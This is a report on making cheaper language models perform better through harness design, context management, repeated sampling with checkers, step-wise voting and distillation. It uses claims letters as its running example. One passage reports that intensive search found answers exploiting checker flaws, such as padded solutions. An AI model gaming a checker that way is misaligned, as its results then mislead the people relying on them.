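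Context management can bring large gains when space is tight. In *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026), a model with room for only 20,480 tokens solved 43 of 169 programming tasks. It solved 72 after Lewis shortened old tool results and made the harness respond to stalled work. But Fan and colleagues found that most of the benefit of context management comes from preventing overflow. The benefit should therefore shrink as models accept longer inputs. At the models' normal limits, the harnesses in Wang and colleagues' study summarised the history in only 2% to 5% of runs.

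Some harnesses also keep notes from one task to the next. Wong and colleagues' agent solved 53.0% of 151 tasks at the first attempt and 54.4% when it repeated them with its own notes, a small gain given that the tasks were identical.

A planning tool keeps a list of steps in front of the model. For the claim, the steps might be to confirm that the policy was in force, establish the cause, check the exclusions, calculate the payment and write the letter. The list makes the model less likely to skip a check or stop halfway. When Wang and colleagues removed the plan from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, it gave up much sooner on hospital administration tasks in a web browser, and its success rate fell from 18% to about zero. Qwen3.6-35B did as well on those tasks without a plan as with one. Fan and colleagues likewise found that planning raised the success of weaker models but mainly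 saved stronger ones from redundant checking.

Finally, the harness can test the work before accepting it. A short program could confirm that the payment matches the calculator's output and that every clause cited in the letter exists, then return any failures for the model to correct. Just asking the model to write tests seems to do little. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) cites an experiment in which prompts encouraging or discouraging tests changed success rates by at most 2.6 points. However, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's odds of success were about twice as high when it tested its code after the last edit. This may be partly because runs that are going well are more likely to reach a final test.

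A program can confirm that a clause exists, but not that the model has interpreted it correctly. If the model misinterprets how three clauses interact, its letter could be wrong and still pass all of these checks.

### Changing the harness and changing the model

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the harness often matters more than the choice between similarly capable models. They ran three models in three harnesses on 100 software repairs. The minimal harness had no retries or checks. The improved one compressed the context, simplified the tools and retried failed calls. The full one added self-checks, loop detection and a way to return to an earlier state. The table shows the percentage of repairs that succeeded, averaged over two runs.

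| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by only 2.5 to 5. But Zhang and colleagues chose models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard, so switching between them was unlikely to make much difference. A harness without retries also sets a low baseline for measuring the harness's effect.

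The differences were smaller when Dan and colleagues compared three working harnesses on 642 programming tasks. GLM-5.3 scored between 95.6% and 96.6%, and Kimi K3 between 96.0% and 97.7%. Scores for Inkling, a weaker model, varied more, from 84.1% to 91.6%. One harness gave the model only a command line, yet it was about as good as the others for the two stronger models. Their scores were so close to 100% that there was little room for improvement, so the result may not hold for harder tasks.

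The medical study used harder tasks and models that differed more from each other. Wang and colleagues attributed 58% of the variation in average scores to the model and 12% to the harness. Another 12% came from some harnesses suiting particular models better, and the rest was variation between repeated runs. No harness was best for every model and type of task. *BC-Bench* (2026), which tests bug fixing in business software, similarly found a statistically significant difference between models but not between two harnesses, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, though this rests on only four comparisons.

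These studies suggest that a bad harness can waste much of a model's ability, but that replacing one good general-purpose harness with another usually improves accuracy only slightly. The replacement can still change the cost considerably. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one of Dan and colleagues' harnesses and 2.6 million in another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a 40-fold difference in token costs between harnesses whose success rates differed by at most eight points.

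### Can a better harness make up for a cheaper model?

Wong and colleagues report that a mid-tier model can match a frontier model if it has the right harness, the software around the model. In their harness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 52.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairs to real software. The more expensive Claude Opus 4.5 solved 52.0% in Anthropic's own harness.

The difference is about five tasks out of 731, and the Opus figure came from Anthropic's documentation rather than a matched run. Zhang and colleagues cite 55.4% for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, which would reverse the result. Dan and colleagues later repaired or removed 480 of the tasks, often because the tests could reject a correct solution.

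The more reliable finding is that Sonnet gained nine points when Wong and colleagues moved it from SWE-Agent, a standard research harness, to their own. Opus scored 54.3% in the new harness, only 1.6 points ahead of Sonnet. But the two models seem to have been close from the start, as Sonnet scored 43.6% in SWE-Agent and Opus had scored 45.9% in the standard harness behind a public leaderboard. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a better harness can close a wide gap.

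A stronger model can also write the harness. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), the best such harness lifted GPT-5.4 mini above GPT-5.4 on all four benchmarks, though GPT-5.4 had no harness, so the comparison favours the smaller model. When the reasoning was hard to turn into fixed steps, the model-written harnesses did worse than one based on human designs.

### A specialised harness for legal work

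In spring 2026, two students on a Stanford reinforcement learning course tested how much a harness designed for one profession could help a small model. They used Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with nine billion parameters, and a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey. The benchmark contains 1,251 long tasks, such as drafting and comparing documents, each with an expert rubric. The students set aside 188 tasks for the final test and kept tasks related to those out of the training data.

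Their harness first classified the type of legal work. It then made the model link each part of its output to a source document and record findings, extracted values and draft clauses in a structured form before writing the final document. If validation failed, the model could correct individual fields without rewriting everything. The students developed this harness through about 200 rounds of automated search, with a coding agent making repairs.

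They also trained the model with reinforcement learning, using the rubric scores as the reward, and tested it in Harvey's plain harness. The table shows the percentage of rubric items met on the 188 held-out tasks.

| System | Plain harness | Legal harness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 40.3 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B after reinforcement learning | 67.5 | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.5 | 75.6 |

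The legal harness closed 64% of the gap between Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5.5 in the plain harness, and reinforcement learning closed 60%. Training the model to imitate records of its work in the legal harness did not help when that harness was removed, and the model scored 39.9%.

Yet no version of Qwen3.5-9B met every rubric item on any task. The tasks averaged 59 items each, and missing a single item fails the task. A lawyer would still have had to complete all of Qwen's drafts.

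The legal harness also lowered GPT-5.5's score by almost ten points. The students had designed it around the small model's weaknesses, and its fixed procedure may have hindered a model that could already organise the work.

The course project's 29-point improvement on unseen tasks is too large to dismiss as chance, and it agrees with the evidence that weaker models benefit from more structure. The harness's 1.7-point lead over reinforcement learning is much less certain. The students calculated their margins of error as if all 11,151 rubric items were independent, although items from the same task tend to pass or fail together. They also used GPT-5.4 mini both to reward the model in training and to mark the final test, which could favour answers suited to that particular grader. The project is a good reason to try a specialised harness first, but it compared only two models and can't establish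 that harnesses generally work better than training.

### When the harness adds little or gets in the way

On routine software repairs, better models seem to need less help from the software around them. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared results on a public leaderboard and found that a more elaborate harness, OpenHands, beat a minimal one by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with a stronger model. Similarly, in Wong and colleagues' tests, one component of a harness, context management, added 6.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4 but only 0.6 for the newer Sonnet 4.5.

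The trend reversed on more open-ended work. When Hu and colleagues had agents write whole programs, the stronger models gained more from a complex harness because they could make better use of it. A specialised job with a fixed procedure is closer to the repairs, so an organisation's harness will probably help less as it moves to better models.

A harness can also make a simple task harder. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters scored 66.6 on writing individual pieces of code without a harness. It scored 39.6 in a harness that made it find the relevant files itself within ten steps. Raising the limit to 75 steps increased the score to 63.5.

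Zhang and colleagues argue that better models will still need harnesses, pointing out that Claude Code's developers redesigned its parts as models improved instead of removing them. Particular parts may still become obsolete, so an organisation that upgrades its model should rerun its tests with each component switched off. A check that caught the old model's mistakes may only slow down the new one. Developers can train a model inside the harness it will use, which makes the two harder to evaluate separately.

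### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Critics soon argued that much cheaper models could do the same with good software around them.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested the claim on flaws that Anthropic had publicised. He isolated the relevant code and asked eight small or inexpensive models to assess it. All of them, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, recognised one of the main flaws. Results varied widely on a subtler flaw, and only one model recovered the full reasoning. Fort concluded that a security company's advantage lies in its whole system and expertise, not in any one model. He founded AISLE, which sells such a system.

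The main objection is that Fort had already done the hardest part of the search. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, compared it to removing most of the haystack before asking for the needle. For an insurer, this would be like giving the model the one clause that decides a claim and asking whether it matters. Fort acknowledged that his experiments did not test searching an entire codebase.

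False alarms were another problem. When Fort gave six models a corrected version of the code, three times each, they reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. He argued that the surrounding system should filter out such errors, which is plausible, but these experiments did not include such a system. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that AISLE's system combines proprietary models with fine-tuned open ones, so the company's own record is not conclusive either.

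Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, distinguishes finding flaws from building working attacks, and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in building attacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Organisations with access to Mythos Preview reported many more flaws, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so the increase could reflect a more extensive search. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in this area was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

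The evidence therefore supports using cheap models to examine code that a good system has already selected. To show that they can replace a stronger model for the whole job, researchers would have to run both in the same harness on the same complete software, with equal budgets, and count false alarms as well as the flaws found.

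## Drawing many answers and checking them

Better instructions and harnesses make a model more likely to get a task right the first time. If a mid-tier model still gets a task right only some of the time, an organisation can run it several times and keep the best answer. This only works if some of the answers are right and the organisation can identify them.

### Ways to spend more computation

The simplest method is to have the model reason for longer, writing out its working before it answers. The working becomes part of its context, so the model can split a calculation into stages and correct earlier mistakes. An agent can similarly be allowed more turns. In *SWE-Master* (2026), raising the limit from 25 to 150 turns brought a software-repair agent to a success rate of 61.4%, with little gain after about 125 turns.

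Majority voting means running the model several times on the same question and returning the most common final answer. It suits answers that a program can compare exactly, such as the payment due on a claim. It doesn't suit letters, because two drafts will almost never match. The right answer can win with less than half of the votes if the rest are split among different wrong answers. But if the answer the model gives most often is wrong, more runs make that answer more likely to win.

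Best-of-*k* selection produces *k* complete answers, scores each with a checker and submits the one with the highest score. A common variation submits the first answer that passes.

Search guided by a checker scores the work while it is still in progress. One version, called beam search, works as follows.

1. Generate 16 possible first steps.
2. Score each step with the checker and keep the best four.
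3. Generate four possible next steps from each of these, which makes 16 again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers are complete, then choose among them.

*SWE-TRACE* (2026) uses a similar method for software agents, dropping weak lines of work early because each full run needs many tool calls.

Separate attempts can run at the same time, but the steps in a chain of reasoning have to be generated in order. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that on competition mathematics, voting reached the same accuracy as longer reasoning up to 1.6 times faster, though it used more tokens.

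### Why repeated attempts help

If a model writes a correct claims letter with probability *p*, then *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. Pass@k, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 0.3, five attempts all fail with probability 0.7^5, or about 17%, so the chance of at least one correct letter is about 83%.

The formula applies to a single task, and it greatly overestimates success when *p* is an average over many tasks. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was right in an average of 27% of its attempts at 128 mathematics problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. When *p* is 0.001, even 100 attempts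 give less than a 10% chance of success, and when *p* is zero, no number of attempts will help. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve such tasks.

Attempts also tend to share errors because they come from the same model and the same prompt. If an exclusion is worded ambiguously, the model may misread it the same way every time. Different models tend to fail on the same problems too, which limits the benefit of adding a second one. In Iyengar's study, mixing one pair of models produced a gain of 1.6 points, compared with the five points expected if their failures were independent.

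### Many attempts at real tasks

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) showed that a model can solve many problems that it fails in a single attempt. They ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, 250 times on each software repair task in the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. It solved 15.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 56% in at least one of the 250. The best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt.

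But Brown and colleagues identified the correct repairs with the benchmark's hidden tests, which an organisation with a new problem would not have. On competition mathematics, they also tried to choose answers without knowing the solutions. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the largest improvement in the share that any selection method got right was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Voting, for example, cannot find a right answer that appears in only 1% of attempts.

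Selection has worked much better in some recent experiments. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, eight times on each of the 500 repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Language-model judges rejected repairs that looked faulty and then compared the rest in pairs, without seeing the hidden tests. The success rate rose from 67.0% for a single attempt to 76.4%. Perfect selection from the same attempts would have reached 79.0%, so the judges achieved 78% of the possible gain.

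Eight more attempts would have raised that limit only to 79.2%. In 89% of the remaining failures, none of the eight repairs was correct, so better judging could not have helped. A limit on the model's capacity would produce this pattern, but so could missing information or a faulty test.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Suppose a checker passes every correct letter but also 10% of incorrect ones. On any attempt, the chance of a correct letter that passes is *p*, and the chance of an incorrect letter that passes is 0.1(1 − *p*). The first accepted letter is therefore correct with probability

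*p* / (*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)).

The chance that a passing letter is correct is 81% at *p* = 0.3 but only 34% at *p* = 0.05. More attempts raise the chance that some letter passes but don't change these percentages, because every attempt has the same chance of producing a correct pass and the same chance of producing a false one.

Iyengar gives a general formula. If the checker passes a share *t* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, an attempt passes with probability *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). The chance of ending up with a right answer within *k* attempts is then

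(*tp* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*).

The table applies this to an easier claim and a harder one, using the checker described above.

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts allowed | Right letter accepted (%) | Wrong letter accepted (%) | Nothing accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 | 73.0 | 17.0 | 9.9 |
| 30% | 20 | 81.1 | 18.9 | 0.0 |
| 5% | 5 | 18.7 | 35.6 | 45.7 |
| 5% | 20 | 33.0 | 62.7 | 4.4 |

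On the harder claim, going from five attempts to 20 adds 14 points of right letters and 27 of wrong ones. An answer that passes only after many failures therefore deserves suspicion. When human experts regraded accepted mathematics answers for *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), the share of wrong answers rose with the number of attempts needed. Language-model judges underestimated the problem.

Whether extra attempts are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, accepted answers are worth having only if more than 80% of them are right. The easier claim barely meets that threshold, and the harder one falls far below it.

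*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this effect on short programming tasks, using a benchmark's original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to establish which programs were actually correct. With the same four-to-one penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computation was free. Several weaker models could never have matched GPT-4o this way, because their programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts.

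A stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, but its errors seem to be harder for tests to catch. In Iyengar's study of 17 models, the tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from a weak model, Vicuna-7B, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. An organisation that changes its model should therefore measure its checker's error rate again.

Adding more judges does not reliably solve the problem, because judges share errors too. In Iyengar's data, at least six of eight language-model judges accepted a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems. Using nine judgements per answer instead of one made almost no difference on those problems. On difficult science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, the gain was as much as 4.8 points.

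A better checker can help more than additional attempts. In *SWE-World* (2026), a software agent solved 55.0% of repair tasks in one attempt. Choosing among eight attempts with either of two older checkers raised this to about 59.5%, while a new checker that predicted a detailed test report for each repair raised it to 68.2%. Giving the checker more information also helps. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues let their judges look through the surrounding code while choosing among repairs by Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, the success rate rose from 67.0% to 69.6% with the same set of repairs.

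### Trading model size for computation

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked whether a small model with extra attempts could replace a larger one. On 500 competition mathematics problems, they compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and made one attempt at each problem. They trained the small model to revise its answers, and separately trained a checker to score each step of a solution. They also sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by how often the small model solved them.

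To make the comparison fair, they gave both models the same total computation, including pretraining. A model with *M* times as many parameters needs *M* times as much computation for both pretraining and use. If *R* is the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number in pretraining, the small model can spend

*M* + 3(*M* − 1) / *R*

times its normal computation on each answer before the totals match. With *M* = 14, that is about 258 times at *R* = 0.16, but only about 16 times at *R* = 22, because the saving on pretraining is spread over many more answers.

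The small model usually did better on easy and medium problems or when *R* was low, while the larger model usually did better on hard problems and when *R* was high. On the hardest fifth of problems, no method of using extra computation made much progress. The results for high *R*, which are the least favourable to small models, are the most relevant to an organisation that buys or downloads a finished model, because it saves nothing on pretraining by choosing a small one.

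The best method also varied with difficulty. Revising one answer repeatedly worked best on easy problems, while harder ones needed a mix of revisions and new attempts. By choosing the method to suit the problem, Snell and colleagues matched ordinary best-of-*k* selection with about a quarter of the computation. Intensive search could make results worse on easy problems because it found answers that exploited flaws in the checker, such as solutions padded with repetitive steps. Continued revision also turned about 38% of the model's correct answers into wrong ones.

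*Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) tested a three-billion-parameter Llama model that answered each school mathematics question four times, with the final answer chosen by vote. Its score came within four points of GPT-4o-mini's at 43% lower cost. Sampling 16 answers per question gave worse results than sampling eight. Both models are old and weak by current standards.

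*General-purpose LLMs as Constrained Crystal Composition Generators* (2026) reports a less encouraging result on a more specialised task, proposing new low-energy crystal compositions. It compared three sizes of GPT-5.4, and the full model clearly outperformed the mini and nano versions. After roughly 3,300 to 4,500 proposals, the mini version had produced more repeats than useful new compositions, so further sampling was increasingly wasteful.

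### Voting on every step

Voting can help much more when a long task is split into tiny steps, because it can correct an error before the next step builds on it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 discs takes 1,048,575 (2^20 − 1) moves. Their system, MAKER, used the inexpensive model GPT-4.1 mini and handled each move separately.

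1. Give the model the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and ask for the next move and the resulting position.
2. Discard any response that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since such responses are more likely to contain errors.
3. Keep asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
4. Pass the winning position to a new call, without the earlier history, and repeat.

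If each vote is correct with probability *p* and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, which is the worst case, the correct answer wins with a lead of *k* votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*).

The chance of completing the whole puzzle is the chance of getting one move right, raised to the power of the number of moves. The model got roughly one move in a thousand wrong, so a single vote per move has practically no chance of finishing a million moves without a mistake. Requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The system completed the puzzle without an error, using at least three calls per move.

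The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step. Larger steps are a much bigger problem. If each call had to produce many moves, two attempts would seldom match exactly, and the computation needed to reach a decision would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call.

Meyerson and colleagues chose a task with unusually favourable conditions. They supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. A short description of the position contained everything needed for the next move. Each move had one correct answer, and a program could compare answers across votes. The errors were also nearly independent. When they ran a trial of 10,000 moves twice, no move went wrong both times.

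Most professional work lacks at least one of these conditions. An adjuster deciding whether a leak was gradual has to weigh the plumber's report against the photographs and the customer's emails, and may discover halfway through that the claim raises a different question. Several explanations of the decision could be equally good, so votes on the wording would never agree. If the model misunderstands the policy exclusion, it will probably do so in every answer.

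Parts of the job may still divide well. An insurer could use voting to extract dates and amounts from the 60 documents in a claim file, then leave the decision to a stronger model or an adjuster. Meyerson and colleagues also tried having models divide the tasks. Early results on multiplying large numbers were promising, but they leave open which important problems can be split this way.

### The cost of many attempts

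At December 2026 prices, one attempt by Claude Fable 5.2 costs as much as four by Claude Sonnet 5.5 or 80 by Claude Haiku 5.5, assuming every attempt uses the same number of tokens and checking is free. But if each Haiku attempt had a low chance of success, more wrong answers would pass the check.

Stopping at the first accepted answer saves money. With a limit of five attempts, the easier claim in the table above takes 2.4 attempts on average. At 25 cents per Sonnet session, that costs about 61 cents, compared with a dollar for one Fable session. The harder claim takes 3.7 attempts on average and costs about 94 cents, for a 19% chance of a right letter. *SWE-Replay* (2026) describes a method that reuses parts of earlier attempts and cuts the cost of repeated sampling by up to 17.4%.

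Human checking can easily cost more than the model. If an adjuster earns $40 an hour and needs three minutes to read a draft, each check costs $2, twice the price of the Fable session. Reading five Sonnet drafts to find a good one would cost $10, more than using Sonnet instead of Fable could save.

In 2024, Brown and colleagues found that five DeepSeek attempts per task solved 29.6% of repairs for a total of $10.80, while one GPT-4o attempt per task solved 24.0% for $39. The comparison favours DeepSeek because hidden tests identified the correct repair at no cost. In the 2026 experiment by Sunkaraneni and colleagues, which included the cost of judges, GPT-5.4 nano reached 76.2% at $1.10 per task. They cite a published result of 76.4% at $1.05 per task for Claude Opus 4.5, which cost much more per token at the time. The settings differed, so this is only a rough comparison, but it shows no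 saving. Opus 4.5 is also well behind the frontier of December 2026.

No fixed rule for dividing a budget between attempts and checks works well in every setting. Iyengar found that every simple rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 percentage points in some setting. Plans based on a small sample of tasks with known answers came within 0.8 points of the best possible choice. Checking can do harm when there is only one attempt. Filtering a software agent's single attempts with a checker lowered its success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected correct repairs and the agent could not try again.

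### Which jobs have a reliable checker

In the research that Stroebl and colleagues surveyed, the only error-free checkers were programs that verify formal proofs. Software tests and language-model judges both let some wrong answers through. Most professional tasks have a checker for some part of the work, and the table shows what each checker is likely to miss.

| Work | Cheapest useful checker | What it can miss | Value of many attempts |
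|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | Proof-checking program | A statement that does not express the intended problem | High |
| Payment calculations | Program that recalculates the total | Wrong figures taken from the documents | High once the inputs are confirmed |
| Software repairs | Automated tests | Situations the tests do not cover | High with thorough tests |
| Extracting dates and amounts | Format rules and voting | A misreading common to most attempts | Moderate |
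| Contract reviews and claims letters | Rubric applied by a model, then an expert | Plausible errors of interpretation | Low unless the model judge is accurate |
| Business strategy and forecasts | Later events | Nearly everything at the time of the decision | Very low |

An organisation can test a checker before relying on it by running it on about a hundred answers that experts have already marked, including plausible wrong ones. The number of wrong answers that pass matters most, because the model can try again if the checker rejects a right answer, but if the checker accepts a wrong one, the process stops and that answer gets used.

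## Training on a stronger model's answers

Extra attempts don't help with a task that a mid-tier model never gets right. Distillation tries to teach the model such tasks by training it (the student) on the outputs of a stronger model (the teacher). This changes the student's parameters, so it doesn't require extra text in the prompt, unlike the written procedures discussed earlier. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), frontier companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers.

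### How distillation works

An insurer that wanted a cheap model to write claims letters could proceed as follows.

1. Collect several thousand past claims that cover the whole range of the work, and set some aside for testing.
2. Give each of the other claims to the teacher and save its letter, along with its reasoning if the teacher shows it.
3. Discard letters that get the payment wrong, cite a clause that doesn't exist or fail an adjuster's review.
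4. Train the student to predict the accepted text one token at a time, with the claim as its input.
5. Test the student on the claims set aside earlier, and collect more examples of the kinds it still gets wrong.

The training in step 4 reduces the loss. For each token of the teacher's text, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the student gave that token. The loss is 1.61 when *p* is 20% and 0.22 when *p* is 80%. The student will learn the teacher's mistakes along with its good work, so step 3 matters a great deal.

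Besides having stronger models write answers, developers use them to create practice tasks, remove errors from training data and grade another model's attempts, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS.

The saved text can be final answers alone or include reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before it answers. A final answer, such as a finished letter, gives the student an example of the right decision. A trace also shows how the teacher reached that decision, for instance by working out that one clause cancels another, and it trains the student to write out its own working.

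### From copied style to copied reasoning

In 2023, several cheap open models trained on ChatGPT's answers seemed to rival ChatGPT. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. People hired to rate the models' answers found them competitive with ChatGPT's. On more targeted tests, however, the models closed little or none of the gap, except on tasks that their training data covered heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's style but not its accuracy, and Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would do better to build stronger base models.

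The exception is important for an organisation with a specialised job, since it can cover that one job heavily.

The case for distillation became much stronger in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length. DeepSeek also released smaller Qwen and Llama models trained on about 800,000 of R1's outputs, most with reasoning traces. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) compares one of these with ordinary Llama models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

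| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 30.4 |
| Llama 8B distilled from R1 | 50.4 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.5 | 46.7 |

The distilled model beat a model almost nine times its size. Style can't explain this, because an AIME answer is a whole number that is either right or wrong. But DeepSeek's recipe differed from the 2023 one in using better base models, long reasoning traces and far more data. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate of 6.4 billion tokens for R1's fine-tuning data, over 40 times the largest amount in the 2023 experiments. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered most.

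Wani and colleagues also claim that distilling a model with eight billion parameters takes 2,000 times less computation than training one from scratch, about 622 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip instead of 1.26 million. The 622 hours exclude the student's own pretraining and assume that R1's outputs totalled only 600 million tokens. Using Epoch AI's estimate of the token count, distillation would take about 6,600 hours, nearly all of it spent running the teacher. Many companies could still afford that, and a specialised job would need far fewer examples.

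Since then, developers have increasingly followed distillation with reinforcement learning, and researchers disagree about how much the traces contribute. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* notes that studies comparing the two methods have reached conflicting results. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that when reinforcement learning followed, data from ordinary commercial services improved a student's reasoning as much as full hidden traces did. In OpenAI's tests, however, students with exact traces did better on coding and defensive security work than students with summaries, even after some reinforcement learning (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*).

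OpenAI used only a little reinforcement learning, which might explain the difference. If extensive reinforcement learning follows distillation, distillation may only need to make the student model succeed on some of its attempts. The quality of the traces would matter more if little reinforcement learning follows.

### A small student on easy and hard problems

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested how much Llama-3.2-3B, a very small open-weight model with three billion parameters, could learn from commercial models. They trained it on about 5,000 problems from each of two benchmarks, GSM8K (school arithmetic in words) and MATH (competition problems). The commercial models' reasoning traces seem to have been summaries, because the companies hide the full reasoning. The last row of the table shows the result with a seven-billion-parameter open-weight teacher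 whose full reasoning was available.

| Training data | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8 | 12.1 |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8 | 14.8 |
| Traces from the open-weight teacher | 57 | 15.2 |

The student learned easy problems well and hard ones badly, whichever teacher it had, which at first looks like a capacity ceiling. Compared with training on answers alone, training on the open-weight teacher's traces closed about 64% of the gap to that teacher on GSM8K, but only 8% on MATH.

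The untrained scores are too low to be a fair measure of what the model could do. A model that gets fewer than one in a hundred school problems right is probably failing to respond in the expected way. But learning the answer format can't fully explain the gain, because training on answers alone would also have taught the format, yet it added less than three points on GSM8K. More likely, the model could already do most of the individual steps, and the traces taught it to write them out.

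A better check is to compare the result with Meta's own fully trained version of Llama-3.2-3B, which scores 77.7% on GSM8K and 48.0% on MATH according to its model card. Meta used different test settings and far more training, but a difference of more than 30 points on MATH means that the 16% reached with a few thousand traces can't be the limit for a model of this size.

The set-up may have held the student back on MATH. Allouah and colleagues capped the open-weight teacher's output at 1,024 tokens plus a short final answer, which would cut off many long solutions. The teacher also got 38% of MATH problems wrong, and the student trained on its traces as they were. But giving more weight to the traces that seemed most useful made almost no difference, so bad examples are probably not the main problem.

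For an insurer with 5,000 good examples, the GSM8K result is encouraging if the model can already do each step of handling a claim but doesn't put the steps together. If the claims require reasoning that the model can't do, the MATH result is probably the better guide.

### When the teacher is too strong

The open-weight teacher did about as well as the three commercial ones, although it was much smaller and older. Its fuller traces may have made up for its weaker ability. Or a small student may be unable to follow a strong teacher's reasoning, much as a beginner may learn little from a proof that skips steps.

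*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) supports the second explanation. In its experiments, models with up to three billion parameters did not consistently benefit from long traces or from larger teachers, and often learned more from shorter, simpler reasoning. A mixture of the two kinds worked better than either alone.

The difference in size doesn't seem to be a problem in itself. R1 has more than 80 times as many parameters as the eight-billion-parameter Llama that learned so much from it. The student's ability probably matters more, and most mid-tier models of December 2026 are far more capable than the students that had these difficulties. An organisation that plans to use a very small student should still try two teachers on a few hundred examples each before paying for a full set.

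### Letting the student write and the teacher score

Ordinary distillation trains the student to continue text that the teacher wrote, but in use the student has to continue its own. Better examples can't remove this weakness. If the student has a 0.1% chance at each token of writing something that the teacher never would, about 63% of its 1,000-token answers will contain at least one such departure. The student is then in a situation that its training never covered, where it may make another mistake, and the errors compound.

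On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the training text.

1. The student answers a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and calculates, at each position, how likely it would have been to write each possible next token.
3. The training software adjusts the student's parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
4. The updated student answers new prompts, and the cycle repeats.

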